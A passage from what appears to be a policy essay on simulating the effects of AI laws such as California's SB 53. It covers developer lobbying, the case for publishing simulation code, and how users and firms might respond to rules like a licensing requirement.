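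Developers have already influenced the laws that a simulation would test. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied. CSIS reports that the California and New York bills both required outside evaluations at some stage but lost the requirement before becoming law, in New York's case after fierce opposition.

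Developers may also lobby for stronger rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. A simulation that includes lobbying should therefore let a developer's position change after an incident, or when a rule would burden its competitors more than itself.

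Developers could also influence a simulation through the data they provide. SB 53 partly limits this by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requiring developers to keep unredacted versions of their documents for five years, but companies can still choose which true facts to emphasise.

Keeping the simulation secret would prevent some of this, but it would also prevent independent experts from finding its mistakes. Publishing it is usually better because, as Lucas's argument implies, a law that works only while developers misunderstand it will probably fail once they learn how it operates. Researchers could test for this by running a role-play exercise twice and letting the players read the simulation's code and results before the second round. If compliance collapsed in the second round, the legislature would learn of the weakness before passing the law.

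### Users and deploying firms

The analogy with markets is much closer for the people who use AI and the companies that deploy it. There are millions of them, so many individual differences average out. They make similar decisions repeatedly, governments already survey them, and a regulator can try a rule on some of them first. A single small business is unlikely to lobby over a simulation.

The insurance simulation makes several predictions that ordinary business data could test. Yuan and colleagues found that simulated firms in digital industries adopted AI before others, as European statistics had led them to expect, with a gap of about a month. When insurance was available, contracts with AI vendors were 16% longer on average. Adoption rates also varied less between industries, with the middle half spanning 11 percentage points instead of 19. Researchers could look for these last two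 patterns as real insurers expand or withdraw cover.

Users' needs can also be measured. Dave and colleagues based the needs of their 51 user groups on evidence about what people in different professions use AI for and worry about. They used their own judgement to turn that evidence into numbers, and did not check the results against users' reported preferences. Researchers could ask nurses or programmers to choose between AI systems with different strengths, then calculate the weights from their choices.

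The few companies that supply AI models remain influential however many customers they have. If a leading developer withdraws a model, thousands of customers lose it on the same day. Modellers can treat the developers' decisions as scenarios and simulate only how users and firms respond. For the MONITOR Act, the leading developer might wait three months for a licence in one scenario and stop selling to Americans in another. The simulation would then estimate how quickly hospitals and software companies switched to other products. Researchers could calibrate that estimate to records of how customers responded when developers withdrew earlier models.
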